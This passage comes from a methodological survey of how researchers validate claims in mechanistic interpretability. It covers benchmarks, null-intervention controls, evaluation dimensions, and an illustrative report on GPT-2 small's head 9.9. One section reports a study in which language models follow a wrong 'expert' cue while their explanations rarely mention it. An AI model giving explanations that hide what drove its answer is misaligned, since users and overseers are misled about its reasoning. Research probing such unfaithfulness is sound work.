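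Using a benchmark does not establish that its fixed choices suit a particular question. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the metric, like the counterfactual input, partly defines the task. The choice of tasks also matters. When the models answered freely, Llama-3.1 8B was right on 69% of IOI prompts. Even a perfect circuit for its logit difference would therefore explain a preference between two names better than reliable success at the task. GPT-2 small was right on 92% of IOI prompts but on no more than 9% of the prompts for any other task.

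Competing for a fixed score also carries the risk that a method could move up a leaderboard by finding circuits that suit the evaluation instead of circuits that reproduce the behaviour. Geng and colleagues point out that treating circuit discovery as a search problem assumes that better circuits get better scores. They showed that the worse of two equal-sized circuits sometimes gets the better score.

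### A control that removes one variable

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard for claims that a network uses a particular piece of information. The test case is a language model that answers a multiple-choice question and then explains its answer. The prompt includes a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is wrong. In three models, this cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses the cue.

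Under the standard, researchers compare every effect with that of a null intervention, which follows the same procedure but carries no information about which option the cue named. In an early patching experiment, for example, copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, partly at the wrong token positions, rather than from information about the cue.

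For the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that distinguish the possible cues, and then either removed the activation's component along a direction or replaced it with its value under another cue. There were two nulls. One was a direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the cue labels. The other was a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. The result counts as evidence only if three conditions hold:

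- The 95% confidence interval for the real direction's effect excludes zero.
- The null reproduces less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the interval for this share.
- The interval for the null's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the real direction had an effect of 0.0028, clearly more than removing the random direction. But removing the direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the result failed, though it would have seemed to succeed if the random direction had been the only control.

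The third condition was too loose to be informative here. Every null passed, and the limit of 0.10 is about 36 times the largest effect of any real direction. Researchers who adopt the standard should set this limit according to the effect size they expect.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all three conditions for one of the two interventions, but the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled direction and about 12 times as large as those along the random one. Scaling every direction to unit length does not prevent this, because removing a direction v from an activation h changes h by |h · v|, which depends on h. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the imbalance, and did not rescale the edits after seeing the result.

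Before the main runs, Eftekharizadeh also checked that the intervention worked at all by making a large edit at the chosen site and confirming that the model's text changed. If a later experiment finds no effect, this check rules out the possibility that the edit never reached the network. It does not show that the much smaller edits used later were strong enough to change the text. Strengthening them until the text changed would have been a search for a positive result, so Eftekharizadeh did not do this.

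The smaller edits almost never changed the text. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons in one run gave an effect of exactly zero, because the model always outputs its most probable token, so the text changes only when that token does. Eftekharizadeh had registered the text as the primary measure and discovered the problem before reading any test results. The text kept that label, so readers can see that the primary measure supported none of the conclusions, which all rest on the probabilities of the next token. Eftekharizadeh had also fixed the rules for this second measure in advance, which makes its results more credible than those of a measure chosen afterwards.

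When an intervention fails these conditions, it shows only that this intervention did not establish that the model uses the cue. A stronger intervention, or one at another site or along another direction, might establish it. Bugaud goes further on advance commitment in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, requiring researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data.

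### Five dimensions of evaluation

A study can have excellent controls and still say little about how much of the behaviour it explains. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions and reporting all of them, including the unfavourable results:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match measured effects | Correlation between score and intervention effect across prompts |
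| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Share of prompts on which the size of the effect is above a threshold |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new random seeds, settings or paraphrases | 1 − Var(s) / E[s²], where s is the effect on each paraphrase |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Share of the score lost when they are ablated, and share kept when everything else is |
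| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Gain in accuracy when people predict the network's behaviour with its help |

Some of these measures complement an average effect well. The completeness measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it can reach 100% even for a head whose effects on different prompts cancel out. The stability measure shows how much the effect depends on wording. If a head's effect is 1 on one paraphrase and 3 on another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 5, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

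Their measure of specificity is harder to use because it depends on the number of control behaviours. It divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and all controls. Suppose an ablation has an effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each control. With four controls, specificity is 2/4, or 0.5, but with 12 it is 2/8, or 0.25, although the component is no less specific. Reports should list each effect separately, and summing the effects makes sense only if they are all on comparable scales.

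Barez and colleagues accept that other formulas may be equally good, that thresholds are partly arbitrary and that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies. Their framework suits comparisons between methods better than reports on a single component, because reporting the effect of ablating one head doesn't require a user study.

### An anonymous reporting list

The shortest list comes from the website Mechanistic Validity, which sorts claims about circuits into tiers by the evidence for them. The site's introduction, its page on causal claims and its IOI case study name no author, institution or published paper, so its recommendations can be judged only on their content.

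The content of Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* is uneven. It gives 87% both as the share of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers by itself and as the share the network loses when the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues reported only the first of these. The page also states, without a source, that removing head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2. That is about four times the drop in the noising experiment described earlier.

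The minimum reporting list in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* is sound despite these problems, because each of its five items has an independent justification:

- the ablation method
- the effect size with a confidence interval
- the effect of ablating the same number of random components
- the full network's score
- whether the researchers tested sufficiency or specificity

However, it is too short to make an experiment repeatable, because researchers could comply without reporting which prompts they used or at which token positions they intervened.

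### What each standard leaves out

A study could meet any one of these standards and still omit something a reader needs:

| Standard | Main demand | What a compliant study could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Numbered assumptions | Replacement value, controls and uncertainty |
| Mueller and colleagues | Shared models, prompts and metrics | Assumptions, and results on any other prompts |
| Eftekharizadeh | A null without the variable's identity | How later components responded |
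| Barez and colleagues | Results on five dimensions | Assumptions, and how later components responded |
| Asiaee | Stated distributions and valid intervals | Random controls and assumptions |
| Mechanistic Validity | Method, effect size and random control | Prompts, positions and assumptions |

None of them explicitly requires a check for compensation, though Lin and Liu's assumption of pathway exclusivity gives researchers a reason to make one.

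### A report for one head

The table below combines these requirements in a report on name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The model, head and task are real, but the experiment and every figure marked † are illustrative. For each line, the last column gives what a reader could not conclude without it.

| Line | Entry | What a reader could not conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, original released weights, no fine-tuning | Whether another result concerns the same network |
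| Site | Output of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), changed as a node, so every later component receives the new value | Whether the effect belongs to the head or to one of its connections |
| Positions | Last token only | Whether the head also matters at earlier tokens |
| Direction | Noising: one corrupted activation placed in a clean run | Whether the test concerns maintaining the behaviour or restoring it |
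| Replacement value and source | The head's output at the same position on a paired prompt, which has the same template and length but three unrelated names | Which information the patch removed, and whether it added evidence for a wrong answer |
| Prompts | 1,000† pairs from the fifteen IOI templates, none excluded; the head was chosen beforehand from the published circuit | Where the result applies, and whether selection inflated it |
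| Metric and formula | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the subject; effect = clean score − patched score, averaged over prompts without normalisation | What a positive number means, or whether averaging ratios distorted it |
| Reference scores | Clean run 3.50†, corrupted run 0.00†, patched run 3.20† | Whether an effect of 0.30† is large or small (here it is 9% of the gap) |
| Controls | The same patch on 100† random heads outside the circuit: largest effect 0.12†. The same kind of patch on head 9.9 in 500† subject–verb agreement pairs: effect 0.01† | Whether patching any head would do this, and whether the head matters equally for another task |
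| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the average effect: 0.27 to 0.33†. Middle half of prompts: −0.02 to 0.62†. Effect negative on 27%† of prompts | Whether the average could be due to chance, and whether it describes individual prompts |
| Compensation check | Direct effect 2.00†, total effect 0.30†, self-repair 1.70†: reduced suppression by heads 10.7 and 11.10 0.80†, other later heads 0.50†, later MLP layers 0.30†, normalisation 0.10† | Whether a small effect means a small contribution |
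| Assumptions | (1) The metric captures the choice between the two names, not the decision to output a name. (2) The patch does not activate routes that are dormant in the clean run. The compensation check counts against this. | Which further results would undermine the interpretation |
| Claim | In GPT-2 small, replacing head 9.9's output at the last token with its output on a matched prompt with unrelated names lowers the indirect object's lead over the subject by 0.30† logits on average, on prompts from the fifteen IOI templates. The head's direct effect is 2.00†, and later changes offset 1.70† of it. | Which of the possible conclusions the researchers are defending |

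Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that a method targets. This claim has two, the total effect of 0.30 and the direct effect of 2.00. A reader given only the total effect might think the head hardly matters on these prompts, while a reader given only the direct effect might expect the network to lose more than half of its preference for the right name.

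The line on patching direction can matter as much as the compensation check. In the experiments described earlier, noising and denoising this head gave effects that differed nearly ninefold, so "patching head 9.9" would not fully describe the intervention.

The interval applies only to sentences from the fifteen templates. Head 9.9 beats all 100 random heads, but with only 100 to compare against, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

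The second assumption shows what Lin and Liu's fifth requirement adds. If nothing had responded to the patch, the researchers could have treated 0.30 as the head's whole contribution to the logit difference. But later heads did respond, and some may have become active only because of the patch. The researchers report the patch's effect with those responses included and do not claim that the network normally relies on the head for just 0.30 logits. To measure how much of the response came from any dormant backups, they would need the direct effects of the other later heads before and after the patch.
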